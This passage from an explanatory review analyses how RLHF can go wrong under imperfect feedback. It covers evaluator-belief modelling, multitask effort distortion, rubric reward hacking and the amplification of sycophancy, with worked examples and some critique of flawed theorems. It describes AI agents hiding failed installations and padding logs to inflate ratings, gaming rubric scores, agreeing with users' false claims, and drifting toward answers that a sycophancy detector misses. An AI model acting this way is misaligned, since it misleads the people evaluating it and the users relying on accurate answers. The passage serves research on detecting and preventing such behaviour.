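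Only the value of the quiet installation is left to find. The evaluator values the silent log at 5d points more than skipping, where d is their probability that the quiet installation happened. A developer who knows d can divide by it to recover the 5, whether the evaluator is trusting and adds 4.5 points (4.5 / 0.9 = 5) or distrustful and adds 0.5 (0.5 / 0.1 = 5). The method fails only if d = 0, because the evaluator's ratings then contain no information about quiet installations.

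The CUDA example has no such comparison, because every log that could come from stopping could also come from a hidden failure. Timing can sometimes help instead. In another of the paper's examples, two hidden states look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time, and that difference is enough to work out what each is worth.

### Training that accounts for beliefs

Lang and colleagues modify RLHF to predict a choice by comparing the values that an evaluator with beliefs B would assign to the two logs, rather than the scores of the two actual sequences. They then adjust the state rewards until the predictions match the evaluator's choices. This requires the developer to know B and the sharpness k.

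They tried this with the simulated evaluator in four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, all with r = 1.

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | Accounting for beliefs | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | installs and hides errors | installs and hides errors | no |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | installs and logs errors | stops after the drivers | yes |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.9 | skips NumPy | installs it quietly | yes |
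| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | installs it with a long log | installs it quietly | yes |

Accounting for beliefs produced the optimal policy in three of the four settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, because the ambiguity remains in that setting. In each setting, all ten training runs led to the same policy, so the luck presumably comes from which candidate the fitting procedure favors, not from chance differences between runs. The theory therefore explains the success only in the two NumPy settings.

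The evaluator in these settings is still wrong about the agent. With d = 0.1, they underrate the quiet installation by 2.25 points on average. But the agent no longer gains anything by correcting that impression, so it stops adding proof to the log.

Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs can also give worse results than ordinary RLHF. Suppose outcomes X and Y are each worth 1 and Z is worth 2. All three look exactly as good as they are, so ordinary RLHF correctly selects Z. But values of 5 for X and −3 for Y also fit the feedback, and a developer who infers these values will train the agent to produce X. Lang and colleagues give a general version of this example. They leave open how to choose a safe set of values from those that fit the feedback, or how to act cautiously when several sets remain.

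### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

No developer will know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 shows that if the ambiguity is zero, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred returns, and therefore in the estimated average return of every policy. The theorem gives no such guarantee if there is any ambiguity.

How small the error must be depends on B. In the NumPy example, a developer who assumes d = 0.8 when the truth is 0.9 infers a value of 4.5 / 0.8, or about 5.6, for a quiet installation. This is slightly too high, but training still selects the right policy. A developer who assumes 0.2 when the truth is 0.1 infers 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. An installation with a long log is worth 4, so training again selects the policy that fills the log. Both developers are off by 0.1, but the distrustful evaluator's ratings depend so little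 on the value of a quiet installation that the same error distorts the inferred value far more.

Obtaining B is the larger difficulty, especially because it can differ between evaluators. Lang and colleagues mention learning it from data, but also suggest that practical work should model beliefs about features instead of whole histories.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. In their model, each sequence has features to varying degrees, and the evaluator gives each feature a positive or negative weight. The true return is the weighted sum of the features that are present, while a rating is the weighted sum of the features the evaluator *believes* are present. For simplicity, their main results assume that evaluators give numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

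This model also covers mistakes by evaluators who see everything. In one example, an evaluator reads short pieces of code and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. One piece contains a vulnerability that the evaluator overlooks. If they notice no vulnerabilities in the other pieces either, their ratings provide no information about how much they dislike vulnerabilities. A reward that favors vulnerable code would fit the ratings equally well.

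Adding one piece of code whose vulnerability the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity. Suppose they rate it −6, and rate the piece with the overlooked vulnerability 2 because they think it is valid. If the two pieces otherwise seem the same to them, a vulnerability must lower the rating by 8. The developer can then correct the second rating from 2 to −6. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if weighted combinations of the features that evaluators believe they see can reproduce the features of every possible sequence. This can hold even if evaluators often miss a problem, as long as they sometimes recognize it.

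However, the correction requires something other than the evaluator to detect the overlooked vulnerability, because the ratings show how bad vulnerabilities are but not which code contains them.

### A belief model that covers the true one

A developer rarely knows which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model of the evaluator is good enough. One belief model *covers* another if, for every set of weights in the second, the first has weights that give the same returns for all sequences and the same ratings for all observations. A covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one. If the covering model has no ambiguity, any weights that reproduce the evaluator's ratings also give the true return.

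The worked example is a two-by-two grid with a fixed button and a movable hand, which starts diagonally opposite the button. The agent takes three actions and earns a point each time it presses while the hand is on the button. The evaluator looks at the grid from below, so they see the columns but not the rows. They see when the agent presses, but notice a move only if the hand changes column.

The evaluator cares only whether the hand and the button are in the same cell, in neighboring cells or diagonally opposite. The developer doesn't know this and gives a separate reward to each of the 16 combinations of positions, but assumes that rotating or mirroring the grid makes no difference and that only presses can earn points. The developer's model covers the evaluator's because the developer can copy any values for the three arrangements onto the 16 combinations.

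It also has no ambiguity:

1. If the agent presses three times from the start, every press must be diagonal. The evaluator rates this at 0, so diagonal presses are worth nothing.
2. If the hand moves into the button's column and the agent then presses, the hand must be directly above or below the button. The rating is again 0, so presses from neighboring cells are worth nothing.
3. If the agent makes another move before pressing and the view doesn't change, there are three possibilities. One move takes the hand onto the button, and two run into a wall. The evaluator considers them equally likely and gives a rating of 1/3. Since a press from a neighboring cell is worth 0, a press on the button must be worth 1.

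Without the assumption about rotations and mirror images, the model still covers the evaluator's model but becomes ambiguous. For example, adding a point to the reward for pressing directly above the button and subtracting one for pressing directly below it would leave every rating unchanged, because the two positions look the same from below and are equally likely. Knowing a little about what the evaluator could plausibly value therefore makes up for some of what they can't see.

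### What the method needs from an AI's internal representations

Nobody can write down a model of the evaluator's beliefs for most of what a chat assistant does. Lang and Forré propose replacing the list of features with a large AI model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes an input. These would cover the evaluator's belief model if a single linear translation turned them into the evaluator's features, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. This translation has to exist, but the developer doesn't need to find it.

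As evidence, they point to sparse autoencoders, which linearly map a model's internal representations to features people can interpret. The AI must also be capable enough to represent what the evaluator misses, such as the vulnerability in the code.

The developer then needs a second set of representations that reflects the evaluator's mistakes. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. The developer could prompt the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Prompting might change only what the AI writes, because researchers have found cases where a model's internal representations indicate the truth while its output is false.

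The developer then fits a linear probe to predict the ratings from the representations that simulate the evaluator's beliefs. The probe assigns one weight to each number in a representation. Applying the same weights to the AI's own representations of the full record gives the estimated return. The observations must also be varied enough that evaluators notice each kind of possible problem at least some of the time.

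A simpler version applies when the evaluator is only missing information and the AI would understand the log no better than the evaluator does. The developer then needs only one AI model and a small change to ordinary RLHF. The reward model is given only what the evaluator saw while it learns from the ratings, and the full record when it scores the agent. It might learn from visible error messages that failed installations are bad, and then penalize the failures that the agent hid.

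The guarantee is weaker when the feedback consists of comparisons, because they determine the ratings only up to an additive constant. With the representations of a typical AI model, that constant can lead to errors that differ between sequences. Lang and Forré leave how much this matters as an empirical question.

Developers could also avoid modeling the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial observations with a few expensive ones based on full records, or letting evaluators question the AI about what happened. Questioning the AI requires a reliable way to elicit the information it has, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

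### No direct test so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of belief-model covering with human evaluators or language models. Lang and Forré ran no experiments, but they suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity, and then varying how much the evaluators see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a related problem, in which an assistant's actions leave a person with less information about the state of the world. According to Lang and Forré, that paper assumes people form rational beliefs, and they propose extending its analysis to mistaken beliefs.

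The closest recent experiments come from Li and colleagues, who trained agents on three tasks in which raters could not see some of the agents' actions. Training for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% on all three. Their method, e-PoG, brought it close to zero while the agents could still succeed at the tasks. In the role-playing task, the agent trained with e-PoG always admitted its errors, and the reward model gave it a low score. These results show that training can reduce deception under partial observability, but they don't test whether a developer can use a model of evaluators' beliefs to recover what they value.

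## Effort spent only on what is measured

An evaluator with complete information and accurate beliefs can still give a score that covers only part of the work, as the delivery company does when it pays its drivers per parcel. Economists modeled this problem decades before RLHF, using workers who have several duties and whose pay depends on only some of them.

### Test scores and fixed wages

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the tests.

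In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks at some personal cost, and an employer pays for the results it can measure. Suppose the tests measure basic skills perfectly and nothing measures higher-order thinking. As long as the teacher does some of both, the best pay rate for basic skills is

b₁ − b₂ · d

Here b₁ and b₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively, and each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces d units of effort on thinking. With b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 2, the best rate is 2 if d = 0.5. If d = 1.5, the best rate is zero, even though basic skills are valuable and the test is flawless.

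A fixed wage can also be best when the unmeasured task is essential. In another of the paper's examples, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. Any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. This result assumes that people do some work willingly without extra pay. The closest counterpart in RLHF is the base policy, whose habits largely survive if the optimization pressure β is low.

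### Rewards that omit what people value

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) connected this literature to AI. It compares a misspecified reward to an incomplete contract and urges researchers to treat misspecification as fundamental rather than as the result of poor engineering.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose reward depends on only some of the attributes people care about. Resources are limited, so past some point the system can improve one attribute only by reducing another. The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only ad revenue and engagement quality.

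Suppose, for illustration, that each rewarded attribute starts at 1, each omitted attribute starts at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, because revenue and engagement were low. It then goes past the best point and ends below where it started.

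Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its reward. This may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very bad. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for any level of true value, the achievable states that are at least that good must form a bounded set. Diminishing returns on every attribute can produce the second condition, because further gains in reward then become worth less than what is given up for them.

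The paper also derives two remedies. People can bar the system from changing the omitted attributes, though this is hard to enforce when nobody has listed them. Alternatively, they can keep revising the reward to cover whatever matters most at the moment. The second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

### Why unscored qualities lose effort

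*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems trained on a score. An output has N qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and the score covers K of them. Each quality has a true weight w, and each scored quality also has a score weight r. Effort raises a quality with diminishing returns, and total effort is fixed because computation is finite.

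A share s of the agent's behavior follows the score, and the rest follows the true weights. (The paper writes s as λ.) The agent therefore acts as if each quality had this effective weight:

- scored: s · r + (1 − s) · w
- unscored: (1 − s) · w

Wang and Huang call the effective weight divided by w the *distortion index*, D. It is 1 − s for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one, because r is positive.

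The argument that unscored qualities lose effort has three steps, assuming that every quality gets at least some effort:

1. In the agent's best allocation, a little more effort adds the same weighted gain wherever it goes. Otherwise the agent would move effort to where it adds more. The ideal allocation has the same property under the true weights.
2. Suppose an unscored quality got at least as much effort as in the ideal allocation. Diminishing returns mean that extra effort there would add no more quality than before, and its weight has shrunk to 1 − s of the true one. By step 1, the weighted gain from extra effort must then have shrunk at least that much everywhere.
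3. Scored qualities have kept more than 1 − s of their weight. Their weighted gains can only shrink that far if each of them gets more effort than before. The other unscored qualities would get at least as much as before. The total would exceed the budget, so the supposition is false.

Wang and Huang compare the trained agent with an ideal agent, which their model produces at s = 0. Since the budget never grows, training on a score can only make this agent worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker puts in more total effort when paid for it, so the employer can weigh that benefit against the effort diverted from unmeasured tasks. Wang and Huang's model has no such benefit, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a flawed score is better than none.

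### Sycophancy as a wrong weight

Wang and Huang explain sycophancy in terms of two qualities of an answer, factual accuracy and user satisfaction. Raters have trouble telling correct but uncomfortable answers from wrong but pleasing ones, so the reward model gives satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy. The agent then puts too much effort into pleasing the user.

In this model, the score covers both qualities but gives a visible one the wrong weight. The raters' difficulty may well come from missing information, but the model represents only how that difficulty affects the weights. Unlike an agent that shows deceptive inflation, this agent misleads nobody about what it did. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will spend effort making their outputs harder to evaluate, but they have only a partial proof.

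Effort also doesn't explain the simplest cases of sycophancy well. A model that can subtract correctly but agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 would need no extra effort to correct the user. Accuracy and satisfaction conflict directly here, whereas in Wang and Huang's model they only compete for the same limited effort. The explanation fits better where accuracy takes work, for instance when an assistant could either check a user's claim or write a warmer reply.

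### An overweighted quality can lose effort

Wang and Huang go further in a corollary, which falsely states that a scored quality gains effort exactly when r is above w. A counterexample has three qualities with true weights of 1, s = 0.5, and score weights of 1.2 and 9 on the first two. Each quality equals √e, where e is the effort spent on it, which satisfies the paper's assumptions.

The marginal gain from effort e on a quality is the quality's effective weight divided by 2√e. This gain is equal across qualities only when effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight.

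| Quality | Score weight r | Effective weight | Squared | Ideal effort | Agent's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 33% | 5% |
| Second | 9 | 5 | 25 | 33% | 94% |
| Third | none | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 1% |

The score gives the first quality too much weight, but the agent still withdraws most of its effort from that quality because the second quality's weight is much higher. If the first quality is user satisfaction and the second is length, the agent writes longer answers and puts less effort into satisfying the user.

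The proof of the corollary correctly shows that effort rises with effective weight, but it does not account for changes in the other weights. A quality gains effort only if its index D exceeds a threshold that depends on all the weights. The threshold is 2.97 in this example, so the first quality, whose index is 1.1, does not gain effort. The corollary implicitly sets the threshold at 1.

The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, which is already a problem for any rule that compares r with w directly, such as a score weight of 9 with a true weight of 1. But the corollary fails even when both sets of weights have the same total. With score weights of 1.1 and 1.9, the first quality's share of effort falls from 33.3% to 31.9%. The corollary can also fail in the other direction: with score weights of 0.9 and 0.1, both below the true weights, the first quality's share rises to 62%.

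At least the quality with the highest D still gains effort and the one with the lowest D still loses it, again provided that every quality gets some effort and the indices are not all equal. If the highest one did not gain, none would, and the agent would leave part of its budget unused. If the lowest one did not lose, none would, and the agent would exceed its budget. A developer can identify these two qualities from the ratio r/w alone, with r = 0 for unscored qualities, because s does not change the order. The change in effort on the qualities in between depends on how effort turns into quality, which a developer is unlikely to know.

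### Do more tools make the distortion worse?

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent correctly passes the output of one to the other. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that runs two checks per tool covers 36% of the qualities with 10 tools and 4% with 100. The share covered tends to zero whenever the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

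The arithmetic is right, but a single check of the final result might cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang respond that an overall score is one number and so covers only one dimension. This doesn't fit their own model, where the true value of an output is also one number. A score that weighted every quality correctly would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on which qualities affect the score, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports.

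Wang and Huang attribute the claim that distortion grows as the scored share falls to their first proposition, but that proposition only compares an incomplete score with the ideal, not with another incomplete score. Whether the claim holds depends on what happens to the score weights. The table shows how much of the ideal value the agent loses when there are 100 qualities, each with a true weight of 1, again with √e and s = 0.5.

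| Qualities scored | Loss if each has score weight 3 | Loss if score weights total 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3% | 1% |
| 50 | 14% | 11% |
| 20 | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 1 | 4% | 80% |

In the middle column, the loss peaks at 20 scored qualities and then shrinks as fewer are scored. A single scored quality takes 14% of the effort, and the other 99 share the rest equally, which is close to ideal. In the last column, the weight concentrates on fewer qualities and the loss keeps growing. The last column arguably fits the idea of s as a share of behavior better, since a score that drives half of what an agent does shouldn't lose influence because it covers fewer qualities. The tool argument may therefore hold with an assumption about the total weight that the paper doesn't state.

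Another corollary describes wider scoring and a smaller s as complements, meaning that each makes the other more worthwhile. The paper gives an intuition for this but no proof, and its inequality implies that they are substitutes, meaning that reducing s helps most when the score covers little.

Wang and Huang suggest testing the tool argument by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody scores. The nearest evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where tool-using agents exploited flaws in their tasks more often when the tasks were harder or formed longer chains. However, chain length is not the same as the number of tools. Making the environments harder to exploit also cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing task success.

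### Evidence from training on checklists

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the distortion index. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. Nadaf's *reward-lens* software (2026) also computes a "distortion index" for reward models, but with a different formula. Nadaf's index measures how poorly a set of test comparisons covers each quality, so a high value marks a neglected quality, whereas in Wang and Huang's index a low value does. Nadaf proposed but had not run an experiment that would leave one quality out of the evaluation, train a model on the resulting reward, and check whether that quality is the one that deteriorates.

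Training on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a second AI model checks off, provides indirect evidence. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B this way and tracked groups of criteria separately. On chat tasks, the total score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated and the score for conciseness fell steadily. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a separate chat benchmark, rose from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8, then averaged 67.4 over the last third of training.

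Conciseness was part of the score but was still sacrificed for more heavily weighted qualities, much like the first quality in the √e example. When Xia and colleagues gave each group of criteria equal influence, conciseness held up better and the late average on Arena-Hard rose to 72.5. The improvement was smallest in medicine, where the original weights were the most balanced. We would expect these results if the relative weights matter. But the researchers did not estimate how much users value each quality, so nobody can calculate D from their results. Longer answers also satisfy more criteria, so conciseness conflicts with the rest of the score whether or not effort is limited.

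*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes in checking the criteria from gaps in the criteria themselves. In one medical experiment, the weaker checker, GPT-4o-mini, gave credit by mistake more often as training went on. Among the criteria it newly marked as satisfied, the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better checker, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

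Better checking did not fill the gaps in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. After training, answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. This fits the prediction that qualities outside the score suffer, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as correlational. They also compared the trained model with the model before training, whereas Wang and Huang prove only that the trained model will fall short of an ideal one.

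## How a small preference for agreement grows in training

A model saves no effort by agreeing with a user that 18 − 12 = 5, so limited effort explains this kind of sycophancy poorly. Shapira and colleagues start instead from the answers the base policy gives. Some agree with the user's mistake and others correct it, and training shifts probability between the two groups. Their model gives the condition under which sycophancy increases and, with a little more algebra, predicts by how much.

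### Training as reweighting

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the base policy. If the policy can take any form, this problem has an exact solution:

trained probability of an answer = base probability · e^(β · r) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the average of e^(β · r) over the base policy's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base policy gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 1 their weights are 2.72 and 1, so the better-scoring answer appears 73% of the time. At β = 2 it appears 88% of the time. An answer that the base policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward, so training in this model can amplify sycophancy only if the base policy already shows some.

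Let g be any behavior that one can score in an answer. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer agrees with a user's false view and 0 if it corrects the user. Theorem 1 states that

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(β · r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. It is positive if answers that show more of the behavior tend to have larger weights. The proof is short:

1. By the formula above, the average of g after training is the base policy's average of g · e^(β · r), divided by Z.
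2. Subtracting the old average of g gives (average of g · e^(β · r) − average of g · Z) / Z.
3. Z is itself the average of e^(β · r), so the expression in parentheses is the covariance of g and e^(β · r).

The proof holds regardless of why some answers have a high reward. Agreement spreads just as much if agreeing answers get a higher reward only because they are shorter.

### How far agreement rises

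Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the false view. Let m₁ be the average of e^(β · r) among these answers, and m₀ the average among the corrections. After training, agreement and correction have total weights of p · m₁ and (1 − p) · m₀. Their ratio gives the new odds of agreement, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of agreement after training = log-odds before + log(m₁ / m₀)

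Shapira and colleagues use this case to show that agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Their formula also predicts how much agreement changes, which Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues does not do for deception.

The simplest case is a fixed reward gap, where every agreeing answer scores the same amount above every correction. Training then raises the log-odds of agreement by β times the gap. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, the odds of agreement are 0.25. With a gap of 1 and β = 1, training multiplies the odds by e, which gives 0.68, or a 40% chance of agreement.

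| Agreement before training | β · gap = 1 | β · gap = 2 | β · gap = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 89% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |

Only the product of β and the gap matters. The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so a reported gap of 1 means little without β, which measures how hard the developer optimized for that reward.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a base policy that is confident of the facts leaves little to amplify, because the change in percentage points is proportional to p · (1 − p). They conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the effect. This holds in the first column of the table, where 1% becomes 2.7%, but by the last column the same model agrees with most false claims, so a low starting rate delays the problem without removing it.

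### Weak and strong pressure can point in opposite directions

When β is small, the change in agreement is approximately β · p · (1 − p) times the reward gap. Whether agreement rises or falls then depends on which of the two groups has the higher average reward, as Theorem 2 states. If agreement starts at 20% and the gap is 1, the approximation gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points at β = 0.1, which is almost exact. At β = 1 it gives 16 points, while the true rise is 20.

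At higher β, a few answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% are charming enough for the reward model to score them at 3. Agreement then scores 0.85 less than correction on average. At β = 1, agreement falls from 20% to 15%, as expected from the averages. At β = 2, each charming answer has a weight of about 403, compared with 7.4 for each correction, and agreement rises to 42%.

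A developer who tested this model after a short training run would see sycophancy falling and might decide to train longer. Shapira and colleagues also give the opposite example, where agreement rises under weak pressure and falls under strong pressure. The reward scores they collected from public models were skewed differently for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, so the problem is not purely theoretical.

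### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the theorem. Let U be an answer's quantile, the probability that a random answer from the base policy scores no higher. Then, if no two answers tie,

change in average g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

An answer wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, which explains the factor N.

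For example, with N = 2, a base policy that agrees 20% of the time produces two agreeing answers in 4% of cases, and one agreeing answer and one correction in 32%. If the agreeing answer scores higher in 76% of those mixed cases, the user sees an agreeing answer 4% + 0.76 · 32% ≈ 28% of the time.

Best-of-N depends only on how answers rank, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, whereas in RLHF it has the same effect as raising β tenfold. Best-of-N can also select an answer that agrees with the user only if at least one of the N draws does. If 1% of the model's answers agree, the best of 16 will agree at most 15% of the time. RLHF has no such limit, so a small increase in agreement under best-of-N does not guarantee a small increase after training.

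### From raters' choices to the reward gap

In this model, the reward gap comes from *mixed pairs*, which are comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a particular pair. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias B as the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over the mixed pairs that the base policy would produce.

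Under the Bradley-Terry rule, log(P / (1 − P)) is the difference between the two answers' rewards. So if the raters follow this rule and the data are unlimited, B equals the average reward gap. Theorem 4 states only that B and the gap have the same sign, but its proof shows that they are equal.

Training can make a model agree much more often even if no rater strongly prefers agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair. The odds of that choice are 1.5 to 1, and training multiplies the model's odds of agreement by 1.5^β. If the base policy agrees half the time, the trained model agrees 60% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters, and more often at higher values of β. A base policy that agrees 20% of the time reaches 27% at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 5.

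Agreement can win most comparisons without producing a positive gap. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 10% are absurd and win only 1%. Agreement still wins 54% of all mixed comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for a typical agreeing answer and −4.6 for an absurd one, so the average over all agreeing answers, B, is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreement wins nearly every comparison, if its rare losses are lopsided enough.

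This caveat has limited importance because B predicts the direction of change only under weak pressure. In the example, agreement starts to rise once β passes about 0.1, and at β = 1 it has gone from 20% to 25%. Training quickly makes the absurd answers so rare that their low rewards no longer matter, leaving the typical agreeing answers. An auditor who computed a slightly negative B from the raters' choices would therefore have little assurance that training would reduce agreement.

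Real preferences may also violate the Bradley-Terry rule. Raters may prefer X to Y and Y to Z by margins that don't add up to their preference for X over Z, so the reward model can't fit all three exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where B is +0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07. Theorem 5 shows that if all preference rates lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model misses them by 2 percentage points on average, the gap is at least B − 0.22. A uniform 56% preference for agreement is about enough to guarantee a positive gap.

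B describes a preference for responses that agree with the user, whatever the user believes. It can be positive both for a user who thinks a policy is a disaster and for one who thinks it is a triumph. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a debate does not remove this preference, because the reward model can learn to reward agreement from either side's prompts.

### Informed raters, mistaken raters and tired raters

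This mechanism can operate even when the evaluator misses nothing. An evaluator may have read the whole conversation and know that the user is wrong, but still find the agreeing answer so much kinder that they value it at 3 and the correction at 2. They then pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time, so the reward gap is 1 and the first column of the table applies.

Lang and colleagues' model includes the evaluator's pleasure in agreement in the true return, so a policy that agrees more often counts as an improvement. The other model makes the same prediction about training but leaves that pleasure out of its definition of a good answer.

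Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why B might be positive. Raters may favor answers that feel supportive and save face, even when they don't share the user's belief. They cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that raters tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. Alternatively, raters may share the user's misconception and choose the answer that matches their own belief.

If the second explanation accounts for much of the preference for agreement, who rates the answers should matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do. Suppose one person in five holds a misconception. Those who hold it choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Independent raters then choose agreement in 40% of comparisons, but users who have just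 stated the misconception do so in 80%. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, training at β = 1 on the independent raters' choices lowers that rate to 14%, while training on the users' own choices raises it to 50%.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. The differences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found between public datasets are consistent with it but could have other causes. Independent raters would solve only part of the problem, because they are less likely to share a particular mistake but may be just as fond of a supportive tone.

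Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material or other strain changes what annotators reward, perhaps toward answers that offer quick and strong emotional validation. If annotators chose two answers equally often when rested but chose the validating one 70% of the time under strain, an even mix of both conditions would yield a 60% preference for it. Collecting more labels from the same mix would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Agreement among annotators would not rule out this bias, because people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

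So far this is a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with less about people who compare chat answers. The validation they describe also need not involve agreement with any belief. But Theorem 1 applies to any behavior, so a small shared preference for emotional validation would grow in the same way.

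### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false view. This multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by e^(−β · λ), so the log-odds of agreement now change by log(m₁ / m₀) − β · λ. Setting this change to zero gives

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, agreement would fall anyway and the penalty is zero.

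With a fixed reward gap, the required penalty λ equals the gap at every β. In the example with the charming answers, agreement scores lower on average, so no penalty is needed at β = 1, but a penalty of about 0.53 is needed at β = 2. If a developer sets λ once and then trains harder, the penalty may no longer be large enough.

Theorem 6 shows that, among all policies that agree with false views no more often than the base policy, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty changes the total shares of agreeing and corrective answers but not the relative frequencies within each group, so it preserves whatever RLHF has taught the model there about clarity or tone.

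The guarantee is modest, because a base policy that agrees with 20% of false claims still agrees with 20% of them after training. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false view. This keeps the average rate constant, but the rate on individual prompts can still rise or fall.

The harder requirement is a detector that reliably recognizes agreement, which users and assistants often express only through framing or emphasis. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small trained classifier, or a linear probe on the model's internal representations. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a penalty based on a linear probe reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. But Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector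 may exploit its errors.

The formula shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the base policy agrees 20% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and the developer sets λ = 1. Suppose also that the detector misses one in ten agreeing answers, perhaps those that only imply agreement.

| | No penalty | Penalty with a perfect detector | Penalty with a detector that misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 65% | 20% | 29% |
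| β = 5 | 97% | 20% | 80% |

At β = 5, nearly all the remaining agreement is of the kind the detector misses, so the result would look like a great success if measured only by the detector.

The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs a way to determine which views are false. Penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. If the model agreed with a correct user 90% of the time and the reward did not otherwise depend on agreement, a penalty of 1 at β = 1 would lower that rate to 77%. Developers can check answers to arithmetic and trivia questions, but people often ask an assistant because nobody has labeled the answer.

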